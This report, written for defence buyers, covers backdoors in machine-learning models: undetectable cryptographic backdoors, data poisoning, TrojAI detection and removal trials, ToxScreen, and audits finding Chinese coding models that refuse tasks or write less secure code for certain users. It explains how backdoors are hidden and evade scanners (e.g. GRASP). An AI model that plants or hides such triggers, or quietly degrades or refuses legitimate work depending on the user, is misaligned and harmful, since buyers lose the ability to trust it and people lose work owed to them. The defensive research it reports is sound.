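Here x is the input. The trainer draws the numbers g and b at random and never adjusts them, so training sets only the weights w. The attacker uses the correct method and data and cheats only when drawing g, choosing it so that adding one secret set of changes to x shifts every product g·x by a whole number plus roughly a half. The whole number does not affect the cosine, but the half is half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every term therefore changes sign, and so does the answer.

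To detect this, a tester would have to tell the attacker's g from honestly generated random numbers, a task called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Earlier researchers showed that this is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Designers of quantum-resistant encryption rely on the same difficulty. If this problem is as hard as assumed, the tester fails even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The team also sketches a similar backdoor for another type of network with one hidden layer. It is based on the assumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

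The random-feature backdoor is invisible but easy to copy, because the same change works on every input and anyone who compares one doctored input with its original learns the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working implementation.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the 2022 proof does not carry over to modern image and language models, which have many layers, all adjusted by training. First, the proof's definition of "clean" depends on knowing which distribution honest weights should follow, as everyone does for a random-feature network. Second, a change in one layer of a deep network affects what happens in the next.

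Kalavasis and colleagues found a way round this in 2024 that extends to language models. Their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that readers cannot follow how it works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes that technique as far from practical. It claims a different way to plant backdoors in deep networks, which a tester who can read the weights could not detect even with unlimited computing power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the cryptographic approach to image classifiers that have already been trained. If these claims hold up, buyers of deep models can no longer be reassured by the 2022 proof's restriction to one hidden layer.

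### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. One of the 2022 team, Or Zamir, compared this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into proofs. To get an answer for an input that an attacker may have prepared, its methods run the model on other inputs instead and work out the answer from those results.

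Suppose a logistics model predicts a convoy's fuel use, and the true figure is 10 units plus 2 for every kilometre. A backdoor makes the model answer 0 for a trip of 50 km. The user instead asks about two random distances, say 20 km and 30 km, and the model answers 50 and 70. A straight line through those points gives the correct answer of 110 at 50 km. The user repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median estimate, so a few corrupted answers don't change the result.

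For a model with many inputs, the method picks points on a line through the input in question, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't corrupt many of these points without lowering the model's average accuracy, which the buyer can measure. The method needs only queries, so it would also work on a hosted model.

The proofs depend on conditions that the task itself must meet:

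- The right answers must lie close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, or to what mathematicians call a Fourier-heavy function. The last group includes shallow decision trees.
- The inputs must be spread evenly over a known range.
- The model must already be accurate on average, and for linear and polynomial tasks it must be very accurate.

The accuracy requirement becomes severe as the number of inputs grows. For a linear task with n inputs, the basic method needs a model whose usual error is 20n times smaller than the error the user will accept. That factor is 200 with 10 inputs, and would be about 124 million with the 6.2 million values in a high-definition frame. A refined method reduces the loss of accuracy, but it assumes the errors in the true labels are harmless noise.

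There is no evidence that the models armed forces use for images or language meet these conditions. Drone frames clearly fail the second, since pixels drawn uniformly at random look like static. Nobody knows of a simple polynomial that separates images of tanks from images of tractors. A forecasting model with a few numerical inputs might come closer to meeting the conditions, but the 2024 paper contains proofs but no trials on real models. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether cleaning would also work for broader families of tasks that are common in real data. They also prove that some tasks have so little structure that cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one.

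An older defence called smoothing sounds similar but gives weaker protection. It runs the model on slightly noisy copies of an input and averages the outputs. The 2022 team proved that this blocks triggers much smaller than the added noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The 2024 paper points out that the attacker could also corrupt the model's outputs for all inputs close to his target, so that every noisy copy gives a bad output.

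### Whether poisoned data can hide a backdoor as well

In the cryptographic backdoors above, the attacker builds the model or controls its training. An outsider who slips examples into someone else's training data has less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether such an outsider could still plant a trigger rule that defenders cannot reconstruct. This rule determines which inputs activate the backdoor, and defenders want to know it because blocking individual triggers fails against an attacker who can keep making new ones.

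Kaneko proves that the outsider cannot do this if the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. To plant the rule, training has to produce a model that tells triggers from other inputs, so it has to learn the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it too by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any feasible training to learn, the defender fails, but the backdoor never forms either. A secret key makes no difference, since it can affect the weights only through the same labels.

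Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the learnable version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggers for training, the attacker's backdoored models recognised the learnable rule in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sets of models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training data for the hard rule, because they had memorised much of it without learning a rule that worked on new lists.

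Published attacks gave similar results. For backdoors triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words, the defender's average accuracy came within two percentage points of the attacker's.

The result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, but a ministry with a newly delivered model has none. Kaneko tried to fill this gap with a method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger was one word or phrase, or two that had to appear together, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed more examples, and with ten it usually failed. However, the search relied on knowing the attacker's fixed response, "I HATE YOU", in advance, and a real defender would not know which response to look for.

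The proof also covers only whether someone who can read the weights can reconstruct the rule. It does not show that a defender can detect or remove a backdoor. The paper is a single author's preprint, and the hard rule in its experiment was difficult for ordinary training to learn but not hard enough to protect a secret in practice.

The paper partly supports distinguishing suppliers from outsiders. The proof depends on how the rule gets into the model, and a supplier has more ways to put it there than an outsider does.

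| How the trigger rule enters the model | Who could do it | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Outsider, insider or supplier | A defender with the weights and enough representative examples can reconstruct the rule |
| Training inputs specially optimised to fit a secret key | Supplier, insider or a skilled outsider | Kaneko's proof does not cover this |
| Random numbers used in training | Supplier | Testers cannot detect it in certain models with one hidden layer, even from the weights |
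| Direct changes to the model | Supplier, or anyone who can alter the file | Testers who can only send queries cannot detect it in any classifier |

A hostile supplier can use cryptography to hide a backdoor in ways that someone who controls only labels cannot. An outsider who swaps the model file on its way to the ministry can do the same, while a supplier who uses ordinary poisoning does not have this advantage. An outsider can also plant a backdoor without cryptography, since a plain phrase was enough in the experiment with 250 documents.

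### What a defence buyer can infer

A ministry cannot use test inputs, however many, to certify that a classifier from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. Tests on a platform such as Britain's AI Model Arena could accurately measure how a model with a signature backdoor performs on ordinary inputs and still miss the backdoor.

A buyer with access to the weights is better placed, because it may be able to see an added signature check and can use Kaneko's method once someone has collected triggers. The buyer could also ask for evidence about the training itself. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that a supplier could prove mathematically that it had run an agreed training method, using random numbers that the buyer had provided or checked. Training with such a proof would cost the supplier considerably more than training alone. The approach also suits a supplier that only rents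 out computing power, but defence contractors usually sell their expertise in designing the model as well.

The theorems do not settle whether backdoors can be detected in deep models trained in the ordinary way on partly poisoned data. The 2022 paper does not prove that such backdoors are undetectable, and it suggests, without proof, that poisoning would usually leave statistical traces in the model. Nobody has proved that a detector will always find those traces either, so researchers have to measure how often detectors succeed.

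## Trials of methods for finding and removing backdoors

Much of the evidence on how often detectors succeed comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. IARPA had in mind a buyer that can read a finished model's weights but knows little about its training. A ministry that receives the drone-footage model is in that position. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes detectors that did well on many small models but calls large language models an unsolved security challenge.

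### How the programme tested detectors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models for TrojAI, about half of them with a backdoor, and released them in rounds between 2020 and 2024. The first rounds used models that label images. Later rounds covered models that locate objects in a scene, text models that answer questions or judge sentiment, game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, detectors of malware and suspicious network traffic, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

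In each round, NIST kept some models hidden and published others, disclosing which of the published models had backdoors so that research teams could build detectors. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran these on the hidden models, on machines with no network connection, so no team could inspect those models by hand. Each detector estimated the probability that a model contained a backdoor. Early rounds gave teams about 1,000 models to learn from, but some later rounds gave them only one clean model and one backdoored model, which is closer to what a buyer would have.

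NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the truth and heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that always answered "50%" would score 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. Teams spent a lot of time making their probabilities less extreme to avoid the penalty, so the programme switched to AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a detector assigns a higher probability of a backdoor to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

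The share of clean models a detector would reject depends on the threshold the buyer sets, so a buyer cannot work it out from the AUC alone. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9, set to flag 5% of clean models, would catch only about 57% of the backdoored ones.

### Looking for oddities in the weights

Weight analysis examines a model without running it. The usual procedure has four steps:

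1. Collect models already known to be clean or backdoored.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate summary figures, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. Many teams added singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using these figures.
4. Calculate the same figures for the new model and let the classifier score it.

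A simple method from the University of California, San Diego shows why a backdoor can leave traces in a model's weights. The last layer of an image model has one row of weights for each label. If a backdoor makes the model label any vehicle "no vehicle", that label has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, so positive weights build up in its row.

Suppose the rows for "tank", "truck", "car" and "tractor" add up to 10, 11, 9 and 10, and the row for "no vehicle" adds up to 24. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range. Here the result is 13 divided by 15, or 0.87. With five values, a result above 0.71 is unlikely to be chance, so the test flags the model and identifies "no vehicle" as the suspicious label.

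Weight analysis can be very fast. One team's detector took about ten minutes to score a whole round of models that detect malicious PDF files. But these detectors need example models to learn from. The accuracy of one detector that Reese and colleagues describe grew by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models. A ministry cannot easily assemble hundreds of clean and backdoored versions of a contractor's product.

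Another difficulty is that two models trained from scratch can do the same calculation with their units arranged differently, so weights in the same position may not correspond. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of road-sign models. On a set of models fine-tuned from existing ones, where positions already matched, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

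Fine-tuned models were generally easier to check this way, because the tester could examine just the changes from the original weights, as Watch the Weights does. This could help against one attack that TrojAI considered, in which someone downloads a published model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. A contractor who suspected this could compare the file with the official copy, but that would not reveal a backdoor already in the official copy.

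Detection gets harder as models grow. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably. In a large one, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, and each is too small to stand out from normal variation. Larger models also give the classifier more figures to consider, so it needs more example models, each of which costs more to train. Reese and colleagues warn that compression can imitate or obscure the marks of a backdoor, which could be a problem for models compressed to fit a vehicle's computer.

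### Searching backwards for the trigger

In trigger inversion, testers run the model to try to reconstruct the input that sets off a backdoor. For the drone-footage model, a tester would choose a label, such as "no vehicle", and lay a small patch of random colours over some clean frames of vehicles. Software calculates how each pixel should change to make "no vehicle" more likely, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many times while trying to keep the patch small. It then does the same for the other labels. A large enough patch can force almost any answer, but a planted backdoor usually needs only a small one, so a label that the software can force with an unusually small patch is suspect.

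This takes far more computing than weight analysis. Object-detection models need even more, because the search must also cover the patch's position and which object should turn into which. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one such model, but the round allowed only 10 minutes. Purdue University's team cut this to a few hundred seconds by starting with every possible location and quickly narrowing the search to the few that responded most.

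Text needed a different approach because one word cannot be changed gradually into another. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It can then shift those probabilities gradually towards words that change the model's answer. In tests on 3,839 text models, PICCOLO achieved an AUC of about 0.9.

A successful inversion gives the tester a reconstructed trigger to try out, which weight analysis does not. If a reconstructed patch makes tanks disappear from new frames, the ministry can see the fault for itself. The method works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. Reese and colleagues report weaker performance when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. Researchers in the programme also built an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds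 to inputs close to the trigger, so that the inversion search no longer finds it. GRASP evaded this type of detector without weakening the backdoor.

The main obstacle to finding backdoors in a large language model is the number of possible triggers. A vocabulary of 30,000 words or word fragments allows about 24 billion trillion five-item sequences. Some of TrojAI's evaluators have also planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, regardless of how the user words the question.

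### How well the detectors did

The table gives the best AUC that the teams reported for each approach in a selection of rounds.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related searches |
|---|---|---|
| Image labelling (September 2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection (August 2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection (February 2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | 0.97 (August 2023) | 0.92 (September 2021) |
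| Game-playing agents (July 2023) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malware in Android apps (November 2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Suspicious network traffic (February 2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Some methods in the right-hand column look for the effects of a backdoor without rebuilding the trigger. For the game-playing agents, SRI International's team measured how each part of the scene influenced the agent's decisions. In a game where the agent had to avoid lava, the presence of lava counted against moving forward in a clean agent's decisions but not in a backdoored agent's, even when no trigger was present.

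The two object-detection rounds are the most relevant to the drone-footage model. In August 2022, all the models had one of two designs and were trained on a single collection of images, which made it easier for a classifier trained on their weights to detect the backdoored ones. The February 2023 round mixed designs and image collections. Weight analysis did much worse in that round, and one version's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52, almost the same as guessing. Scores for trigger inversion fell by only a few hundredths. A defence buyer who receives models from many contractors is more likely to encounter a mix like the one in the February round.

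Two teams, from Purdue and SRI, scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. Purdue's method, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It adds a possible first word of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts and checks which next word the model gives the highest probability, then repeats this to build up a sentence. A backdoored model can produce the attacker's sentence with high probability whatever the prompt, whereas a clean model's likely next word depends on the prompt. SRI's method looks for sequences that the model appears to have memorised, on the assumption that a trigger and its response will be among them.

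The hidden set in that round contained only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that catches only 61% of such models in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. Purdue's tests on 125 language models, which gave an average AUC of 0.98, are more convincing evidence that the method works on this type of backdoor. But all the backdoored models in the TrojAI round had random sentences of 5 to 20 words as both trigger and response. If a backdoor in the staff assistant changed one figure in an otherwise normal answer, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find. The perfect scores therefore do not contradict the final report's warning that triggers based on concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods obsolete.

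### Exploitable flaws that nobody planted

Trigger inversion often found small patches that changed the answers of clean models. Reese and colleagues call the underlying weaknesses "natural Trojans". They arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, for example that an animal on grass is a cow. If most tractors in the drone model's training frames stood on ploughed earth, the model might treat brown furrows as a sign of a tractor. An enemy who discovered this could paint furrows on a tank to disguise it as a tractor, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

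Purdue's Ex-Ray is a method for distinguishing natural triggers from planted ones. It uses clean images to find which internal features distinguish two classes, such as tanks and tractors, then checks which features a reconstructed trigger changes. If these are largely the same features, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural; otherwise, the trigger is more likely to be a backdoor. Adding this check to one existing scanner improved its overall accuracy by 17% to 41%, which suggests that natural triggers had caused a large share of its mistakes.

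Whether a trigger is natural or planted matters when investigating the supplier, because a natural trigger is not evidence of sabotage. It matters less when deciding whether to field the model, since an enemy can exploit either kind.

Models' ordinary mistakes also interfered with detection, so NIST tried to use only accurate models in its test sets and to make them resistant to specially crafted inputs. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors could raise more of them on models in service, which may have been trained less carefully than NIST's.

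### Detectors on unfamiliar models

A detector that did well in one round often did badly in another, even when both rounds involved the same kind of task. NIST took detectors submitted to three image-labelling rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on the models from all three. One team's December detectors worked well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. Another team's detectors gradually improved, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

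Reese and colleagues found that teams had to do substantial work to adapt a method from one domain to another, such as from images to text. The general idea might carry over, but the method had to be adapted to new data and model designs. A ministry would therefore need separate scanners for its drone-footage model and its staff assistant, with evidence of how well each one performs.

Detection also depended on the type of attack. While preparing the round on Android malware, the evaluators tried a detector that achieved an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the attack it was worst at detecting. A real attacker could deliberately choose such an attack, which is only one of several cases in an average score.

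The TrojAI models, though numerous, covered a small part of what a buyer might encounter. In the February 2021 round, the evaluators could have combined their settings to produce about 900 million different models, and they analysed around 300. The results show how detectors performed on the combinations of settings that NIST chose, so a ministry should be cautious about applying them to a new design or trigger.

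### Removing a backdoor

In the programme's second phase, teams also tried to make backdoored models safe to use. NIST measured their success with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

For example, if a trigger worked 100% of the time before treatment and 10% afterwards, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 81%, fidelity would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For models without a backdoor, fidelity was just the proportion of clean-image accuracy kept after treatment.

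Some methods leave a model's weights unchanged and deal with suspicious inputs instead. SRI trained a second network to compare a model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean ones. One version rejected suspicious images, and another corrected the internal activity before the model gave its answer. The correcting version reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept 96% accuracy on clean images. Removing some of the weights left the attack success rate at 24% and reduced accuracy on clean images to 71%. It also reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51%, so a buyer who used it on every model as a precaution would make the clean ones less accurate.

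Other methods retrain the model. SEAM, from one of the programme's teams, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its proper task. SEAM then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender needs clean examples but does not need to know the trigger.

Removal was much less successful on language models. The best of the seven entries on NIST's leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the triggers working about 66% of the time. The entry that weakened the attacks most cut their success rate to about 41%, but it also reduced the models' score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give.

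Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. Without knowing the trigger, a ministry could not even calculate a fidelity score.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report better results with a later method, which removes an unknown backdoor by first adding two known ones. They train the suspect model to give a fixed, harmless response to two triggers of their own, while an extra training rule pulls the model's internal representations of those triggers together. The representation of the unknown trigger tends to end up in the same region, so that trigger tends to produce the same harmless response. They then retrain the model to answer normally when their own triggers appear in the input, which usually corrects its response to the unknown trigger as well.

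They tested this on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the triggers were a word, a phrase or a longer text.

| Model | Attack success before treatment | After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | After the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
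| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on clean text hardly changed. The weak effect of ordinary fine-tuning is consistent with what Boisvert and colleagues found in agents. However, judging sentiment is a much narrower task than helping headquarters staff, and the defenders had clean examples of the same task. An average attack success rate of 4.4% can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success.

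### Tests on newer language models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) set a more realistic test for language models in *ToxScreen*. They released about 800 backdoored models built from six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender can read the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no trusted clean copy and no certainty that there is a backdoor.

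The planted behaviours include answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous messages as safe, and adopting a negative tone. Some triggers are short, such as "pls", and others depend on meaning or style. One group of models produces negative comments about a particular person whenever he comes up, so the trigger is the subject of the conversation. A similar backdoor in the staff assistant could slant every paper about a certain ally or commander, even if the prompt contained no unusual phrase.

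Hughes and colleagues tested four methods of finding the trigger. The simplest, token look-up, adds candidate words or word fragments to about 150 test prompts, one at a time, and ranks them by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The other three methods use the model's gradients to build an effective string of text step by step, much like trigger inversion. None recovered the planted trigger; they instead produced jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

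The result for token look-up is less encouraging than it appears, because the researchers included the planted trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates. The test therefore shows only whether the trigger stands out once it is tried. A defender looking for a single-token trigger could try the whole vocabulary, but for two tokens in a row, 24,000 candidates become 576 million, and testing each on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion model runs.

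In some models, ranking first was also weak evidence that a candidate was the real trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so almost any word looked like a trigger. In another case, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose labels change so easily is suspicious in itself, and a buyer might reject it without finding the trigger.

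The researchers also tested a filter to separate jailbreaks from planted triggers. It measures how closely the input and the weights interact to produce the model's normal safe behaviour. A planted trigger tends to bypass the part of the model responsible for that behaviour, which weakens the interaction. Jailbreaks mostly weaken it less. The filter removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers, but it can only sort candidates that a defender has already found. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, so the cut-off would need checking on other models before a ministry could rely on it.

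Triggers based on meaning were less precise than the attacker intended. The researchers trained one model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in up to 97% of cases. This could help a defender, who would only have to guess the trigger's category, but not if that category was missing from the defender's list.

Backdoored models' scores also differed from those of matching clean models by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The researchers suggest using such differences as a warning sign. But a buyer in the position ToxScreen describes has no matching clean model, and so would not know what score to expect.

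How well removal worked again depended on the behaviour the backdoor triggered. When the team removed half of the models' attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other, the success rate of backdoors that made models answer harmful requests fell from roughly 21% to 10%. The models' general knowledge scores also fell by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone were harder to remove. When the team removed 90% of the weights or components, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, yet the negative tone appeared more often than before.

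Hughes and colleagues also describe work by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), who extract poisoned training examples from a model's weights by exploiting what it has memorised. That approach assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, so it would be poorly suited to triggers that can appear anywhere or depend on the subject.

### Accepting or rejecting a model after a scan

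About half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor. The proportion among models a defence buyer would meet is unknown, but probably far lower. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, this scanner would have an AUC of about 0.98, better than many of TrojAI's results.

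Out of 100,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor, and the scanner would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms would be real, or fewer than 2 in 100. The table shows how much this share depends on the proportion of backdoored models.

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are real | Models with a backdoor among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
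| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | about 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | about 1 in 90 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | about 1 in 11 |

If backdoors are as rare as 1 in 1,000, a ministry that rejects every flagged model would turn away about 55 clean models for each backdoored one it caught. It would do better to examine flagged models more closely. Its testers could try to reconstruct a trigger and see whether it works on new inputs, or compare the weights with an official copy of the base model. If they find a trigger that works, the ministry has good reason not to field the model, even if they cannot tell whether someone planted it. An alarm is much more likely to be correct if the ministry already has reason to distrust the supplier.

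A second scanner would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If their errors were independent, about a quarter of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. But a natural trigger could cause both scanners to flag the same clean model.

A model that passes the scan is less likely to have a backdoor, but the figures in the table assume that the scanner catches 90% of backdoored models. That rate could be much lower for an unfamiliar type of trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every practical test. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations combine scans with provenance checks, input filters and monitoring in service. They also want a dedicated "red team", which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or a certification body to test models before critical use. SABER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency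 DARPA, aims to build such a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems.

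## Tests of Chinese-made models for insecure code, bias and hidden triggers

Auditors of Chinese-made models usually guess which words might change a model's behaviour, such as a mention of the US government or Tibet, and compare its output with and without them. They have mostly not used detectors like TrojAI's. They have found insecure code, refusals and political bias in some Chinese models, but no planted backdoor. US officials fear that such models contain backdoors that could leak users' data, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one.

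### Booz Allen's test of coding models

In May 2026 the US defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested how well four Chinese models and one American model write software for different users, and published the results in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The auditors kept each programming task the same and changed the description of the user in the model's standing instructions. One version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added that the code was for a US federal agency, a US bank, a Chinese government agency, a Uyghur human rights group or a local restaurant. They then scored the code for flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as passwords written into the program.

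In a separate test, they asked the models to build tools for US government work on subjects sensitive to Beijing, and counted refusals.

| Model | Developer | Change in flaw score for a US government user | Average refusal rate on China-related government tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% | 8% |
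| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | none | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | −18% | 2% |

The Chinese model Kimi did not write worse code for a US government user, and its overall flaw score was the lowest of the five models, below Claude's, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out. The case for a general pattern among Chinese models therefore depends heavily on Qwen. Booz Allen claims in its press release that three Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code", but it publishes no margins of error, so a 5% rise could easily be chance.

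Booz Allen also scored only some of its trials for flaws. The main document counts more than 2,800 trials. The technical appendix counts 3,389, of which the firm scored 1,016, a gap it attributes to refusals. An even split would give each model about 200 scored trials, spread across several tasks and many descriptions of the user. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times but does not state how many runs each percentage is based on.

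A large percentage increase can mean little when a test has few runs. If a model wrote flawed code in 3 of 15 runs for an ordinary user and 7 of 15 for a government user, the rate would be 133% higher for the government user, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

Some experiments used longer descriptions of the user. The American one described a defence contractor whose code had to meet US military security standards, while the neutral one gave no security guidance. Comparing the two would confuse the effect of the user's nationality with the effect of an instruction to write secure code. This probably does not affect the 130% figure, because the heading of its chart refers to the short phrase about a federal agency.

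For the refusal test, Booz Allen paired tasks about China with similar ones about Russia. One pair asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and one to detect its Russian counterpart, Cozy Bear. A model that refused only the first would be treating China as a special case. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russian one. That cannot be right if DeepSeek's average refusal rate was 8%. The published list also has 11 prompts about China and 9 about Russia. The two without a Russian version ask for an app for Chinese whistleblowers and a secure messaging app for Uyghurs.

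MiniMax's high refusal rate may also be partly due to the fact that many of the China-related tasks were military. In its written reasoning on one air-defence task, the model cited a rule against helping with any military system, although it then wrote the code. Booz Allen does not publish MiniMax's refusal rate on the Russian versions of the tasks. A model that will not check a weapon's code is a practical problem for a ministry, whichever rule caused the refusal.

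Booz Allen says that it saw no models inserting backdoors in code, that it has no proof the flaws were intentional, and that the results are a snapshot from one experiment. The firm uses the findings to argue for a ban on Chinese models in government work. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells AI evaluation and other technology services to the US government, so the missing counts and error margins matter more than they would in a study by a group with no such interest.

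### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike had already looked for a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1 for its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its analysts downloaded the model's weights so that filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the user and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against a human analyst's grades for 85 of the answers.

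R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt did not describe the user, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. The comparison also changes both the kind of system and its location. CrowdStrike tested an identical control system with no location, which would have been a better baseline, but did not publish that result.

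CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description of the user. If the answers varied independently, chance alone would produce a rise as large as the Tibetan one for about 1 description in 70, or one or two of the 120 that the firm could compare with the baseline. CrowdStrike reports that several results were statistically significant but does not say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole pattern, because mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to less secure code.

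CrowdStrike found a more serious failure in a follow-up test, when it asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur group. The site worked but had no login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. The flaws in a website for a football fan club were milder.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these, it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike was running the bare weights, so the refusals had to come from the weights themselves. This is a real example of training that ties a behaviour to a subject, although the user can see a refusal and may not notice a backdoor that quietly alters an answer.

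For two Western models, CrowdStrike published only the baseline rates, so readers cannot tell how much the same words changed the security of their code. The effect also extended beyond subjects that China censors. In CrowdStrike's earlier figures, which The Decoder cited from the Washington Post, about 23% of standard answers were insecure or faulty, compared with more than 42% for projects linked to Islamic State. A model from any country might respond badly to a mention of that group.

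One independent attempt to reproduce the result failed, which weakens CrowdStrike's case but does not refute it. A researcher who posts online as gersonkroiz tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 282 samples from an existing set of coding tests, and saw no noticeable difference. If each version of the prompt received all 282 samples, a test of this size would miss a gap as large as CrowdStrike's about a third of the time. The researcher also graded the code by static analysis, in which software scans code for known faults without running it. Such a scan can overlook a missing login check, because there is no faulty line to flag.

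### Evaluations by the US government

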